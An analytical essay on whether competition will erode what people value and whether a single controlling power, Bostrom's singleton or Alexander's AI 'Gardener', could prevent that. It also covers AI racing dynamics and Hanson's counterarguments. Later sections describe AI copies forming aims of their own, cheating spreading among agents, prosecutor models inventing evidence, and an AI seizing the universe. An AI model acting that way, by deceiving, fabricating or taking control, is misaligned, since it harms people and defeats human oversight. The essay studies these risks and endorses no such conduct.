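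Competition could also change what people value. Even if a later generation stopped competing and chose its own future, it would choose according to values that competition had already shaped. This is a problem for any plan to compete first and enjoy the gains later, because the descendants who inherit those gains may no longer value what their ancestors did.

Assadi sees three ways to avoid an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but do harm in the long run. Independent powers could coordinate closely enough to do the same. Or defence could be so much easier than attack that each community could ignore its competitors. If competition is certain to decide the future when all three are missing, then

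P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of these).

Assadi argues that dismissing the danger takes a lot of confidence about a very uncertain future. He gives no numbers, but if the three probabilities are 60, 50 and 50 per cent, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 15 per cent. If there is also a 20 per cent chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first, the figure falls to 12 per cent. To get the product of three equal probabilities below 1 per cent, a person would have to be at least 78 per cent sure that each safeguard would work, assuming that the earlier ones had failed.

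Someone who thinks the strategy-stealing assumption is nearly true might reject Assadi's starting point. If good agents could keep their share of resources whatever their rivals did, they could keep up without any of the three safeguards. But they would still have to stop competing at some point to use what they had won, and Assadi thinks this would be safe only once they no longer had to fear attack.

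A few isolated peoples once had that kind of security. Foragers on the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean kept their way of life long after farmers had taken over most good land on the continents, because no one had ships that could reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will make travel between groups of galaxies impossible. Each group will then be safer than those islands were, but its inhabitants would have to hold out until then without using up what they were saving.

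## The case for a single controlling power

Bostrom and Alexander both looked for a way to end the competition without waiting tens of billions of years to be safe from competitors, and concluded that it would take a single power with no rivals.

Bostrom begins by supposing that competition, if nobody intervenes, would eliminate eudaemonic agents, the ones that keep consciousness and activities worth having for their own sake. Step by step, his argument is:

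1. Eudaemonic agents are less fit than some other agents that exist or could exist.
2. If nobody intervenes, the fitter agents will drive them out or leave them with a vanishing share of the world.
3. People could prevent this in only two ways. They could keep the fitter agents from arising, or they could change conditions so that a eudaemonic life was no longer a disadvantage.
4. Keeping the fitter agents from arising cannot be enough, because some already exist and new kinds will appear.
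5. Changing the conditions makes a society less productive.
6. A society with rivals will eventually lose to the more productive ones.
7. So only a society without rivals, a singleton, can change the conditions for good.

The first two statements are suppositions, and Bostrom takes no view on whether they are true. He rejects the fatalist's claim that people would be helpless if they were true. Evolution made human beings, but no law of nature stops them from changing its course. They would have to act together, because if only some people chose a eudaemonic life, the others would multiply faster and eventually replace them.

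### Keeping dangerous types from arising

Advanced technology could almost eliminate accidental changes. An upload could compare a new copy with the original several times before running it. Engineers could encrypt the instructions of a self-replicating machine so that any random change would almost certainly destroy the machine instead of altering it. Doctors could screen embryos for mutations.

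But new kinds of agent also appear when minds learn, grow up, acquire new abilities or combine modules from different sources. Bostrom doubts that anyone could predict all the results. An upload might love music at age 30 but care only about copying itself by age 300. A society could try to prevent this by banning experiments on minds and any change in its organisation, but he thinks such a static world would be bad in itself.

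He suggests a partial protection that he calls a safety pact. Before changing its own mind, an upload could give a trusted friend, or a copy of itself, the power to reverse the change if the upload would not have approved of the result beforehand. This might help people who want to keep their values, but it would do nothing about those who would be glad to lose them.

Such people already exist, and they are the bigger obstacle because they would go on multiplying even if no new dangerous type appeared. Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to make them disappear. He still thinks prevention is worthwhile where it is ethical, takes few resources and addresses a clear harm, as with a law against building powerful AI systems with goals hostile to human values.

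### Changing what counts as fit

How fast a type of agent multiplies depends on its surroundings, which for people include laws and customs. A burglar, for example, does better in a town without locks or police. Bostrom objects to describing support for eudaemonic agents as help for the weak, because a society's rules partly determine who is weak.

Bostrom prefers to tax the outsourcing of mental functions and subsidise minds that keep theirs. A general ban would be the simplest rule, but he considers it costly because he assumes that outsourcing is the most efficient way to do many jobs. Suppose an upload could earn 40 units more by outsourcing its arithmetic, 10 more by outsourcing its use of language and 2 more by outsourcing decisions about its own life. A ban would cost it all 52 units. With a tax of 15 units on each outsourced function, it would outsource only the arithmetic and keep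 25 of the extra 40 units. The government could spend the other 15 on minds that outsource nothing. Society would give up only the 12 units from language and life decisions, instead of all 52.

To protect eudaemonic minds, the tax and the subsidy together have to cancel their competitors' advantage. In the earlier example of minds with twenty functions, a mind that outsources everything earns about 149 units, while one that outsources nothing earns 100. The table shows how much the government would have to transfer to give both types the same income. It assumes that no mind changes type because of the tax and that staying alive costs 90 units.

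| Share of minds that outsource everything | Tax on each of them | Subsidy for each other mind | Income of every mind | Left after the cost of living |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 36.75 | 12.25 | 112.25 | 22.25 |
| 50% | 24.50 | 24.50 | 124.50 | 34.50 |
| 75% | 12.25 | 36.75 | 136.75 | 46.75 |
| 100% | 0 | – | 149.00 | 59.00 |

With equal incomes, neither type could afford to multiply faster than the other. The government would also have to limit copying, or new copies would soon use up the subsidy.

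Deciding who should receive the subsidy is harder. If the government paid minds for being conscious, an unconscious program could profit by imitating a conscious one, and scientists do not agree on a test that would expose it. A tax on outsourcing is easier to collect, but it protects consciousness only if outsourcing is what destroys consciousness, and some AI workers might never have been conscious.

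Bostrom would ban only the most dangerous types of agent, such as those with psychopathic tendencies. He does not want to tax all other non-eudaemonic agents out of existence, since some, such as robots that feel nothing, could be useful to eudaemonic agents.

### Whether a free market would do the job

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that a free market would be enough to protect what people value. An economist might object that intervention is unnecessary, because people who value music already pay for it and governments see no special need to tax investment so that people will enjoy themselves more. On this view, everyone in a free market could decide how much to invest and how much to spend on a life worth living.

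*Property may not be safe.* If agents that never rest become very powerful, they might take what the others own, in a single coup or through many small thefts. They might also persuade governments to pass laws that favour them. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but Bostrom expects the more productive side to gain overall. Even perfect protection of property would not stop a wasteful race for unclaimed space, because it would cover only what someone already owns.

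*Values may change.* Suppose that in each generation 1 per cent of eudaemonic agents come to care only about multiplying, and none change back. After 100 generations about 37 per cent of the original group would still be eudaemonic, and after 1,000 generations only about one in 23,000. The group would shrink unless at least as many agents changed in the other direction.

*Each person may leave the cost to others.* Suppose a million people would each pay $100 to be certain that happy, conscious beings will exist in the distant future, and a fund of $10 million could guarantee it. If each dollar raises the chance by one in ten million, it is worth $10 to the million people together, but only a thousandth of a cent to the person who gives it. So nobody gives, even though all would be better off if each gave $10.

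These reasons for doubt aren't equally strong. The worry about changing values is the easiest for technology to reduce. Bostrom mentions error correction and backup copies, and Shulman made a similar point about space probes. The third reason applies much more to the distant future than to the present, because someone who loves dancing benefits from her own dancing and needs no subsidy to do it. It also supports having a government rather than a world government, since one country could set up the fund, though each country might then leave that to the others.

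The danger to property is the most serious, and it leads Bostrom to ask what would happen if property protection broke down completely.

### Why one country's taxes would not be enough

A single country could adopt Bostrom's taxes and subsidies within its borders. If half of its minds outsourced everything, each mind in the country would have 34.5 units left after the cost of living. A rival country where every mind outsourced everything would have 59 units per mind, or 71 per cent more, to spend on factories, weapons and copies. These measures would therefore stop selection among the country's own minds but not among countries.

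Over time, the country with the tax would either lose its wealth and power to its rivals or have to abandon the policy. With uploads this could happen quickly. It might also begin before any rival was strong enough to attack, because a government that expected to be overtaken in fifty years might cancel the subsidies now. Eudaemonic life would then disappear because governments feared competition.

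A singleton would lose just as much output, but no one could take advantage of the loss. Earth would have fewer factories than it might have had, but more minds capable of enjoying what the factories made.

### What could be a singleton

According to Bostrom, a singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and can control major features of its territory, such as taxes and who gets which land. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent colonies existed within reach. But the universe could contain many singletons if they were too far apart to affect one another.

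This definition covers very different arrangements. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or a stable alliance of leading powers. It could also have no central office, since Bostrom would count all advanced cultures together as a singleton if they came to accept basically the same values.

He also describes a moral code that enforces itself by telling its followers to favour one another. Suppose an agent loses 2 units in each dealing by following the code, but receives a favour worth 5 units if the other agent follows it too. An agent that deals with others at random gains by joining if more than 40 per cent of them already follow the code. Each new member then makes joining more attractive to the rest, until everyone follows it. If fewer than 40 per cent follow it, members gain by leaving and the code dies out. The code also works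 only if agents can tell who really follows it.

A singleton could enforce only a few basic laws and leave people free to pursue their own aims, as in a liberal democracy. If a superintelligent machine enforced those laws, people might hardly notice it from day to day. The singleton could permit experiments because it could still step in if one turned out badly.

Distance would not have to break up a singleton either. A singleton that settled other stars would need to enforce its laws on colonists it could not reach for thousands of years. Bostrom suggests designing every colonist with a fundamental desire to obey those laws, including a law requiring them to give all their descendants the same desire. If nobody knew how to do that reliably, the singleton could postpone settling space until someone did.

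Any singleton, good or bad, can solve global coordination problems. Bostrom warns that an oppressive one could become global and permanent, with no neighbouring state to invade it, take in refugees or set a better example. He therefore argues that eudaemonic agents would need a singleton to survive, but not that every singleton would save them, since a dictator with no use for art or friendship could tax people who sang.

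### How Alexander arrives at the Gardener

Alexander reaches his conclusion by arguing with three other bloggers about what a society should do when it cannot defeat the forces of competition.

Nick Land thinks a society should obey nature. In his view, societies defy it when they feed people who could never survive on their own or let their culture decay, and they will decline as a result. Alexander replies that natural selection does not favour what is good. Some wasps, for example, lay their eggs in living caterpillars, which the young then eat from the inside, and natural selection does not eliminate them. Even if patriarchy made a society stronger because women had more children, that would not make it good for women. He thinks Land also overlooks the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. If that is right, the mind that wins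 the competition could be highly intelligent and still have only worthless goals.

Another blogger, Hurlock, trusted in spontaneous order, meaning order that arises without a planner, and considered it arrogant to try to control the process. Alexander agrees that competition has given people many good things, but he regards them as unlikely accidents of a process that has no purpose and could destroy them just as easily. He compares these forces to a god, and says it is arrogant to expect that the god will care about one's civilisation, agree to a bargain or be kept out by a wall. Trying to replace the god, in his view, is at least a plan people can act on.

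The wall is Warg Franklin's proposal. He lists capitalism, war, evolution and the spread of ideas as the forces that threaten civilisation. He wants a society to shut them out as far as it can and to control them at home through strong central authority and binding traditions. Alexander has rarely agreed with anyone so strongly about the danger, and he can imagine such a society being tolerable. But he expects it to fail because other societies would not shut themselves off. Their diseases, armies, ideas and cheaper goods would still come in, or they would cause a catastrophe that crossed the border.

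The walled society could refuse to compete and be destroyed, give up the values it was protecting and join in, or spend more and more of its resources on the wall. Bostrom makes this point about the local power, but Alexander adds dangers that do not depend on which side is more productive, such as an epidemic that starts in a poor and badly run neighbour.

Alexander had already considered handing one country to one ruler. In theory, a monarch has won every competition for good, so he has no reason to sacrifice anything to stay ahead. But the country would then depend on the whims of one person, and Alexander cites Caligula as an example of the danger. The monarch would also still face other countries. Sean Goedecke, who blogs about AI, suspects that Alexander dislikes dictatorship mainly because he thinks it would not work. Goedecke adds that real dictators have faced competition even at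 home, because they always depend on an inner circle of generals and cronies.

A machine, unlike a human ruler, might not need generals. Alexander therefore concludes that a superintelligence with human values must control the entire universe, since any region outside its control could produce a rival. He assumes that rapid self-improvement would put one system so far ahead of everyone else that it could permanently suppress all competition, including competition for its own position. He thinks humanity would be doomed if several systems improved this fast at once.

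### The two conclusions compared

In an essay on Alexander and Yudkowsky, Carlsmith treats the Gardener as an example of Bostrom's singleton, though it is one of the most demanding. When Alexander first uses the comparison, his gardener decides where everything should go and removes whatever does not fit. Bostrom's singleton might do little more than run two tax codes, one for eudaemonic agents and one for the rest, and could leave most people and machines alone. Someone who fears an all-powerful machine could accept Bostrom's argument and hope for a federation of democracies instead.

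Bostrom leaves open what anyone should do now, while Alexander calls for action. Alexander says he wants humans, or something that respects them, to rule the universe.

Earlier in his essay, Alexander is less certain. He says that central control risks another Stalin, while the absence of control leaves people in every trap, and he calls this trade-off a really hard problem. Carlsmith observes that by the end of the essay, Alexander has chosen central control and accepts a substantial risk of a Stalin. Bostrom gives the same danger as a reason to hesitate in his closing paragraph.

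Carlsmith also sees an awkward resemblance between this plan and what Alexander fears. An AI that seizes the universe to make paperclips and a human who seizes it to do good both want all the resources for their own purposes. Traditions such as individual rights and checks and balances developed partly because well-intentioned people had sought too much power before. Carlsmith grants that being willing to accept power if it came without ethical problems is very different from trying to become a dictator. Alexander's remark about the job is closer to the first attitude, but his call to install a Gardener is harder to read that way.

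The essay ends with a more hopeful idea that fits poorly with the rest. Alexander imagines Elua, a god of art, love and other gentle things, whose enemies have a surprising number of accidents. As Carlsmith notes, this suggests that goodness has some power of its own, and it is unclear where that power would come from if goodness is just one goal among many. If goodness does have such power, perhaps because kind people find it easier to cooperate, competition is less dangerous than Alexander claims and a Gardener is less necessary.

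### Whether nothing else would work

The most obvious alternative to a singleton would be a well-defended local garden. The sixth premise, that a society with rivals will eventually lose to the more productive ones, rules this out. Alexander's stated reason is that no wall can keep out all competition. Bostrom is less consistent. He first calls it questionable whether eudaemonic agents could keep stronger neighbours from taking their property, but later makes the much stronger claim that a local power protecting them would "ensure its own eventual demise".

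Whether that claim is true depends on how much easier it is to defend than to attack. Suppose that a garden and its rival start out equally rich, that the garden grows by 1 per cent a year and the rival by 2 per cent, and that an attacker needs ten times the defender's wealth to win. The garden is then safe for about 234 years. If the attacker needs a thousand times the defender's wealth, the garden is safe for about 701 years. A hundredfold increase in the wealth an attacker needs therefore only triples the time, and if the difference in growth continues, the rival eventually becomes rich enough to win.

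But growth cannot continue forever, because accessible matter and energy are limited. If the rival and the garden both grew for 500 years and then stopped, the rival would be about 138 times as rich. The garden's thousandfold defensive advantage would still be enough to protect it, and it could last for as long as its inhabitants maintained it. The sixth premise is therefore a prediction that defence will not be strong enough by the time growth ends, rather than a law of evolution, and nobody yet knows whether it is right.

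In this example, a surviving garden would have less than 1 per cent of the two societies' combined wealth, and Bostrom counts the loss of the rest as a disaster. A singleton might be the only way to prevent that loss, although some eudaemonic agents could survive without one.

In a section he calls a detour, Bostrom examines another possible exception, a general war for resources after the protection of property has broken down. Ecologists would expect the less efficient side to die out, but he doubts that there would be two neat sides. Unlike plants and animals, the fighters could form alliances, and eudaemonic and ruthless agents might end up on the same side.

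If minds could bind themselves permanently to an alliance, each coalition would bargain before the war for the support of uncommitted agents, and some eudaemonic agents might demand protection as a condition of joining. If their coalition won, its other members could never betray them, so they would be safe despite being less productive, even though nobody had set up a singleton beforehand.

Bostrom answers that the victorious coalition would be a singleton, because it would have no outside rivals and would enforce basic laws on its members. To last, it would also have to tax or ban dangerous agents at home so that none of them could overthrow the agreement. War would lead to the same result but do much more harm, and it might kill everyone first.

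This saves his conclusion but shows how much it depends on a broad definition of "singleton". If independent powers made a treaty strong enough to stop all destructive competition, Bostrom could call the treaty a singleton too. His claim that only a singleton can control evolution then comes close to saying that only worldwide coordination can solve a worldwide coordination problem. The claim still excludes both the garden and a group of powers that leave one another alone without common rules.

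The detour weakens the case for building a singleton in advance more than the case for having one. If bargaining among rivals can produce protection for eudaemonic agents, those agents need something to offer when the bargaining begins, such as wealth, skills or votes, but they may not need to control the outcome.

Alexander's version leaves less room for such bargains, because he expects a superintelligence to be stronger than everyone else combined. A permanent treaty among great powers that protected what people value would fit Bostrom's conclusion, but it would disprove Alexander's claim that only a Gardener could provide that protection.

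## Whether one power could arise and stay free of competition

Bostrom's singleton could form slowly. He points to the long rise from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, nation states and international bodies, and says that if the trend continues it leads to a singleton. Alexander's Gardener has to arrive faster. One machine must get so far ahead that nobody can stop it, and it must already have the right values. It must then keep control of its own parts and stay safe from outsiders permanently.

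### A lead large enough to end the contest

Alexander's plan depends on one AI system improving itself so quickly that it ends up "light-years ahead" of everyone else, and he thought that several such systems at once would be fatal. Bostrom also thinks a breakthrough in AI could plausibly lead to a singleton, because whoever made it could use it to keep others from catching up.

No company had such a lead in late 2026. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives October scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 55. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon both scored 53.

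Moonshot then published Kimi's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with enough hardware could run it. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi was 93 days behind the public frontier on 3 December, meaning that Anthropic had released an equally good model 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. For five major open models since 2024, the gap on the day of release ranged from 64 to 175 days, with no steady trend. The research organisation Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

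These figures cover only models the public can use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. One company could therefore be further ahead than it looks, though its rivals may have unreleased models too.

A lead of three months could still be decisive if progress became fast enough. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, which increases the total research effort, which in turn produces better AI. The important question is whether this loop would keep speeding up without additional computing power.

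Suppose that an AI's research ability takes 12 months to double, and that each later doubling takes 30 per cent less time than the one before. All the doublings then fit into 12/(1 − 0.7) = 40 months, unless physical limits stop them sooner. When the leader reaches 40 months, a rival three months behind has completed only about seven doublings, so the leader has three months of overwhelming superiority. If each doubling instead takes 30 per cent longer than the last, the leader's research ability after 40 months is only about 11 per cent greater than the rival's.

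There is good evidence that AI now speeds up AI research. OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for every day of human work, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). The company also announced that it had an "automated research intern", which Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

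Davidson thinks the additional labour has roughly doubled the pace of progress so far. Some economists had expected a shortage of computing power for experiments to prevent even that, and he thinks they have been proved wrong. But the shortage could still slow progress later, and he calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined how well OpenAI's models predict unseen text after pretraining and before any further training. They found that the error measure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. If AI research agents caused this acceleration, the loop in which AI speeds up AI research may already be strong.

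The LessWrong user gw (2026) offered a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. gw argued that OpenAI had failed for two years to make this first stage of training larger. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of human research at once and use computing power it already had, which would produce a sudden jump without any help from AI. The measure also leaves out the later training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code, as Anthropic's chief scientist, Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

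Some evidence also suggests that rivals can soon catch up with a company that pulls ahead. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), nostalgebraist compared AI companies' progress on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and it led the field for a while. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in late 2025, and it took the lead. On this reading, Anthropic adopted the same kind of training about a year later. An advance that spreads this quickly gives nobody permanent control, unless the leader can do something irreversible before it spreads.

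Today's narrow gaps between AI companies make it less likely that one system will pull far ahead, as Alexander forecast, because an intelligence explosion that started in one company could start in the others within months. They don't refute his forecast, which concerns a period of self-improvement that has at most begun. Alexander thought that several explosions this close together would be fatal, but they would be fatal only if the resulting systems could not strike the kind of bargain that Bostrom imagined among rival coalitions.

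### The race to build it

Alexander's essay recognises that a superintelligence could have the wrong values. One of his two nightmares is a machine that turns everything into something like paperclips "because we weren't smart enough" to direct it properly, and he calls this the ultimate trap. He presents the danger as a failure of understanding, and doesn't discuss who would build the Gardener, how they would know that its values were right, or what their competitors would be doing meanwhile.

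Yet his own objection to Warg Franklin's walled garden applies here. He says a society inside the wall might wisely decide not to develop powerful AI, but everyone outside would go ahead. A company that stops to check its Gardener's values has the same problem, because its competitors can go ahead.

Suppose two companies are equally close to building a Gardener. A careful builder gets the Gardener's values right 90 per cent of the time and a hurried one 60 per cent of the time. If both work at the same speed, each has an even chance of finishing first, and if only one hurries, it always wins. Each company values its own successful Gardener at 100 and a failed one, whoever built it, at zero. The table shows the average value a company can expect, depending on how much it values a successful Gardener built by its rival.

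| The company | Its rival | If the rival's success is worth 0 | If the rival's success is worth 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 45 | 81 |
| Hurried | Careful | 60 | 60 |
| Careful | Hurried | 0 | 48 |
| Hurried | Hurried | 30 | 54 |

A company that cares only about winning does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does. So both companies hurry, and the chance of disaster rises from 10 to 40 per cent. This is a multipolar trap in which the companies sacrifice safety, and the winner could be the paperclip machine that the Gardener was supposed to prevent.

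If each company would be nearly as happy with its rival's success as with its own, it does best to take care when its rival does too. But it still does better to hurry if its rival hurries, so each must also trust the other not to rush. With these numbers, mutual care is stable only if each company values its rival's success at more than about 33.

Alexander writes about human values as if people agreed on them. If they did, it would matter little who built the Gardener, and there would be less reason to race to build it. People have much more reason to hurry if they expect a rival company or government to build a machine that serves the rival. The prospect of permanent control gives them even more reason, because the loser would get no second chance.

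A large lead would reduce the competitive pressure. A company two years ahead could spend a year on checks and still finish first, while a company three months ahead could spend less than three months. Because today's competitors are close together, a would-be Gardener would find it harder to gain a decisive lead and would have less time to use it well.

The speed that Alexander relies on has the same drawback. If a system goes from roughly human ability to total dominance within weeks, people have little time to notice a mistake in its values. Kaplan writes that people must avoid AI self-improvement without human oversight because they are so uncertain about alignment, the task of giving AI the right goals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Senior scientists at two leading competitors thus want to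 avoid the rapid, unsupervised self-improvement that would give Alexander's machine its lead, while their companies continue to compete.

Bostrom warned that trying to create a singleton by force could be harmful and dangerous if others still had significant power. A state that expected a foreign machine to rule it forever might attack before the machine was finished. He added that trying to prevent a singleton can also be dangerous.

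### Rivals inside the palace

Alexander called a monarch an "unincentivized incentivizer", who sets other people's incentives and has none of his own. Goedecke and Alexander's readers objected that real rulers depend on the people who carry out their orders, as even Stalin depended on the army and the party elite.

One reader argued that dictators and elected leaders differ mainly in how many people they must satisfy, a difference that can make a dictator's incentives worse. Suppose a ruler has 1,000 units to spend on staying in power. If he depends on ten generals, he can give each 100 units and neglect the country. If he depends on a million voters, he can give each only a thousandth of a unit, so he does better to build roads they can all use. On this view, competition partly causes bad government under dictators, and Alexander was wrong to treat it as the whim of one man.

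A machine ruler could avoid much of this by filling government posts with copies of itself. A general who was an exact copy of the ruler would start out wanting what the ruler wanted. If the copies cared only about their shared aim, they would have no careers to protect and might accept being switched off, much as worker ants die for the colony.

The machine would not begin in that position, because until it had its own robots, power stations and chip factories, it would depend on people who could refuse to help. It might have to offer them favours, as any new king does. It could also make promises to early supporters that shaped its later rule.

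Copies would also change as they worked. If each of a million copies had a one in ten million chance per day of developing an aim of its own, about 37 would do so each year. The ruler could replace every copy each night with a new copy of a verified original. No rebel would then last more than a day, but the loyal copies would lose everything they had learned that day.

To keep what its copies learned, the ruler would have to decide which copies' experience to save. Copies that reported impressive results would have more influence on the next version than copies that admitted failure. This is still selection, and it rewards whatever the ruler measures. The prosecutors that Wei and colleagues trained on a juror's verdicts learned to invent evidence even though they had no rival. A ruler that judged its copies by their reports could teach them something similar.

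Copies also share their weaknesses. An argument or false data that corrupts one copy may corrupt a million, whereas human officials rarely all fall for the same trick. Vaid's experiments, in which cheating spread among AI agents that could see one another's work, give some reason to worry about this. A ruler could use AIs of several different designs to check one another, but their goals might not be identical.

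A machine with many copies has an advantage over a king, who can't remove his generals' ambitions. It can inspect its copies, restore them from backups and decide how many of each to run. It might prevent competition among them through this supervision, but only if it can check their motives as well as their results.

### Distant colonies and alien neighbours

Supervision becomes much harder across space. A message takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so a ruler on Earth could not respond to a rebellion on the far side until long after it had succeeded. Bostrom's answer is to build every colonist with a lasting desire to obey the singleton's basic laws. He also proposes that the laws demand stricter checks on each new generation of colonists as technology improves, so that the probability of disobedience approaches zero.

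Even if each new colony's chance of being disloyal falls toward zero, the expected number of disloyal colonies grows if the number of colonies rises faster than that chance falls. Suppose the first generation has ten colonies, each with a one in a million chance of being disloyal, and every colony founds ten more in the next generation. If better checks halve the chance with each generation, the expected number of disloyal colonies grows fivefold each time, and the expected total after ten generations is about 24. If the checks make disloyalty twenty times rarer with each generation, the expected total over all generations is only 0.00002.

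One disloyal colony might not matter much because loyal neighbours would surround it, though they might be unable to remove it if defence is easier than attack in space. A colony with locust-like values could also race ahead into unclaimed territory. Bostrom considers this a fundamentally technical problem and thinks the singleton should wait until it is solved.

Waiting would be risky if an alien civilisation was already on its way. By Bostrom's definition, a government of the whole Earth is not a singleton if an alien civilisation is within reach. His argument against a local power would then apply to humanity as a whole, because a civilisation that spent part of its output on art and leisure could lose to a neighbour that spent everything on growth. Alexander wanted a Gardener for the entire universe, but no one can put a Gardener in charge of civilisations they have not yet met.

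Civilisations too far apart ever to affect each other pose no threat to each other. A neighbour that is distant but reachable is a harder case. Suppose aliens a billion light years away start to expand at nearly the speed of light, and humanity starts a million years later at the same speed. The two meet about half a million light years closer to Earth than if both had started together. Humanity loses only 0.1 per cent of the distance it would have covered in that direction, so a long delay to make colonists reliable could be well worth it.

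If two singletons meet, the outcome again depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage. If attack does, a Gardener that had never faced a rival would need to have been preparing for one all along. Two singletons would find it easier to negotiate than millions of independent colonies would, unless either singleton wanted expansion for its own sake.

All of this assumes that there are aliens to meet, but nobody has found any. A singleton might control everything within its reach without ever meeting any. A dispute in 2026 concerned whether it could then relax.

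### Pressure without rivals

In *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), the LessWrong writer lumpenspace challenged the idea that a superintelligence could keep a simple, pointless goal for ever. The writer accepts that intelligence doesn't make a mind kind, and that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible in principle. But as its understanding of physics changed, the maximiser would have to keep working out what counts as a paperclip. A competitor that values intelligence for its own sake wouldn't have to make that effort. Following Nick Land, lumpenspace expects competition to favour minds whose main aim is to become more intelligent.

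A singleton, or single ruling power, is the obvious exception, because a machine with a foolish goal needs to win only once and can then suppress everyone else. Lumpenspace calls this the real crux and grants that it could happen, but replies that a singleton would still have to repair itself, watch for unfamiliar dangers, police its descendants and prepare for threats it could not fully predict, and that intelligence would help with all of these tasks.

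A reader suggested that being a singleton might not be so hard, because the largest organisations on Earth seem to control a growing share of its resources. A stable singleton might therefore exist before anyone settled space. Lumpenspace answered with examples of powers that had dominated smaller worlds, including Rome, the Mongol khanate and the British Empire. The British Empire was highly inventive at its height, then stagnated and broke up, and its parts went on competing. On this view, a singleton would likewise either keep becoming more intelligent or fall apart.

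The fall of empires such as Rome and Britain is weak evidence about singletons. Those empires had powerful neighbours, rulers who died, and subjects with ambitions of their own. A singleton would by definition have no outside rivals, and if it were a machine, it would not have to age. The empires show that dominance over a region doesn't last, as Alexander and Bostrom had both said.

Another reader objected that the original thesis about intelligence and goals concerns which minds someone could design, not which would win a competition. In a universe without competing agents, a designer with a deep enough understanding could build a mind to pursue almost any goal, and a successful singleton would face almost no competition. A third reader noted that a machine might know its goal was an accident of training without being bothered by it, just as people know that evolution gave them love for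 their children and still love them.

A Gardener could also need intelligence to survive without having to sacrifice everything else for it. Suppose it has to spend 10 per cent of its resources on research, repairs and watching for danger. It can spend the other 90 per cent on whatever it values, as long as its upkeep stays at that level. In a multipolar trap, a rival that copied its methods but spent everything on growth would eventually overtake it. A Gardener has no such rival, though physical hazards could still destroy it if it were careless.

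Lumpenspace's argument is stronger on the risk that a singleton's own parts become rivals. If the singleton grows careless, a faction that values power slightly more than the others could expand unnoticed, and selection would begin again. The post lists evidence that would count against its view, such as very capable models that kept their original goals through large changes in how they understood the world. Such evidence would be encouraging for anyone hoping to build a Gardener, provided its original goals were the right ones.

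One participant in the discussion thought that an engineer could build a singleton whose goal never changed if the goal was narrow enough to write out in full and fix permanently in a chip. Goals that combine many requirements are harder to fix this way, because they may contain contradictions that appear only when someone tries to satisfy them all. Human values are much more like this second kind of goal. If this is right, it would be easier to keep the goal of a singleton built to make paperclips unchanged than the goal of one built to help people flourish.

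## The danger of a permanent ruler, and coordination without one

Suppose engineers solved these problems, so that a singleton could arise, keep its goals and stay in power. Whether anyone should want one would still depend on how likely it was to be good, how much harm a bad one would do, and what would happen without one.

Suppose a good singleton is worth 100 points. The table shows how likely a new singleton must be to turn out well for it to be a better bet than continued competition.

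| Value of a future left to competition | Chance needed if a bad singleton is worth 0 | Chance needed if a bad singleton is worth −100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 52.5% |
| 50 | 50% | 75% |
| 80 | 80% | 90% |

Alexander expects competition to destroy nearly everything of value, which puts him in the top row. If a failed Gardener would leave nothing of value, he should accept even a small chance of success. If it would torture people, even he should require a more than 50% chance of success. Someone who expects competition to go fairly well should refuse a Gardener unless success is very likely.

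A singleton could go wrong through tyranny, stagnation or mistaken values. A stagnant regime may treat its subjects well, but its institutions decay and nothing replaces them. A regime with mistaken values may be kind and efficient, yet permanently enforce a moral error its founders never noticed. For example, a world government founded in 1700 by the most respected people of the day would probably have protected slavery.

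### Hanson's defence of competition

Hanson answered *Meditations on Moloch* after the philosopher Agnes Callard asked him to comment on it. He sees enormous risks in helping one AI to grow extremely fast and conquer everything. He agrees that if people could easily and reliably create a god to run a utopia, perhaps they should, and he might accept the gamble if every alternative were almost certain to end up worthless, but he thinks neither condition holds.

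Hanson's main worry is what he calls system "rot and suicide". States, firms and cultures decay or destroy themselves, and until now others have replaced them. Hanson accepts that competitors usually cooperate internally, as the employees of a firm do, but he says that competition at the outermost layer has been the only robust cure so far. A world government would end competition at that layer. He also fears that a central ruler would keep people from settling distant places it could not easily control. Bostrom himself says that a singleton could delay settling space widely until it had the technology to keep itself stable.

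Suppose any political system has a 5 per cent chance per century of decaying beyond repair. A single world system then has a 60 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years, and less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting ten thousand. If there are twenty independent systems and neighbours rebuild any that fail, civilisation ends only if all twenty fail in the same century. The chance of that in any given century is about one in 10²⁶ if the failures are unrelated. But a nuclear war or an engineered plague could destroy all twenty at once, and rivalry makes such weapons more likely.

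Hanson also points out that competition has governed life on Earth for four billion years, and creatures with brains for at least half a billion. He judges that these creatures' lives have on average been worth living, so competition has not yet come close to destroying all value. This is evidence against the idea that competition quickly ruins everything, although people disagree about whether most wild animals have good lives. It is weaker evidence about what a world without competition at the largest scale would be like, because no such world has existed.

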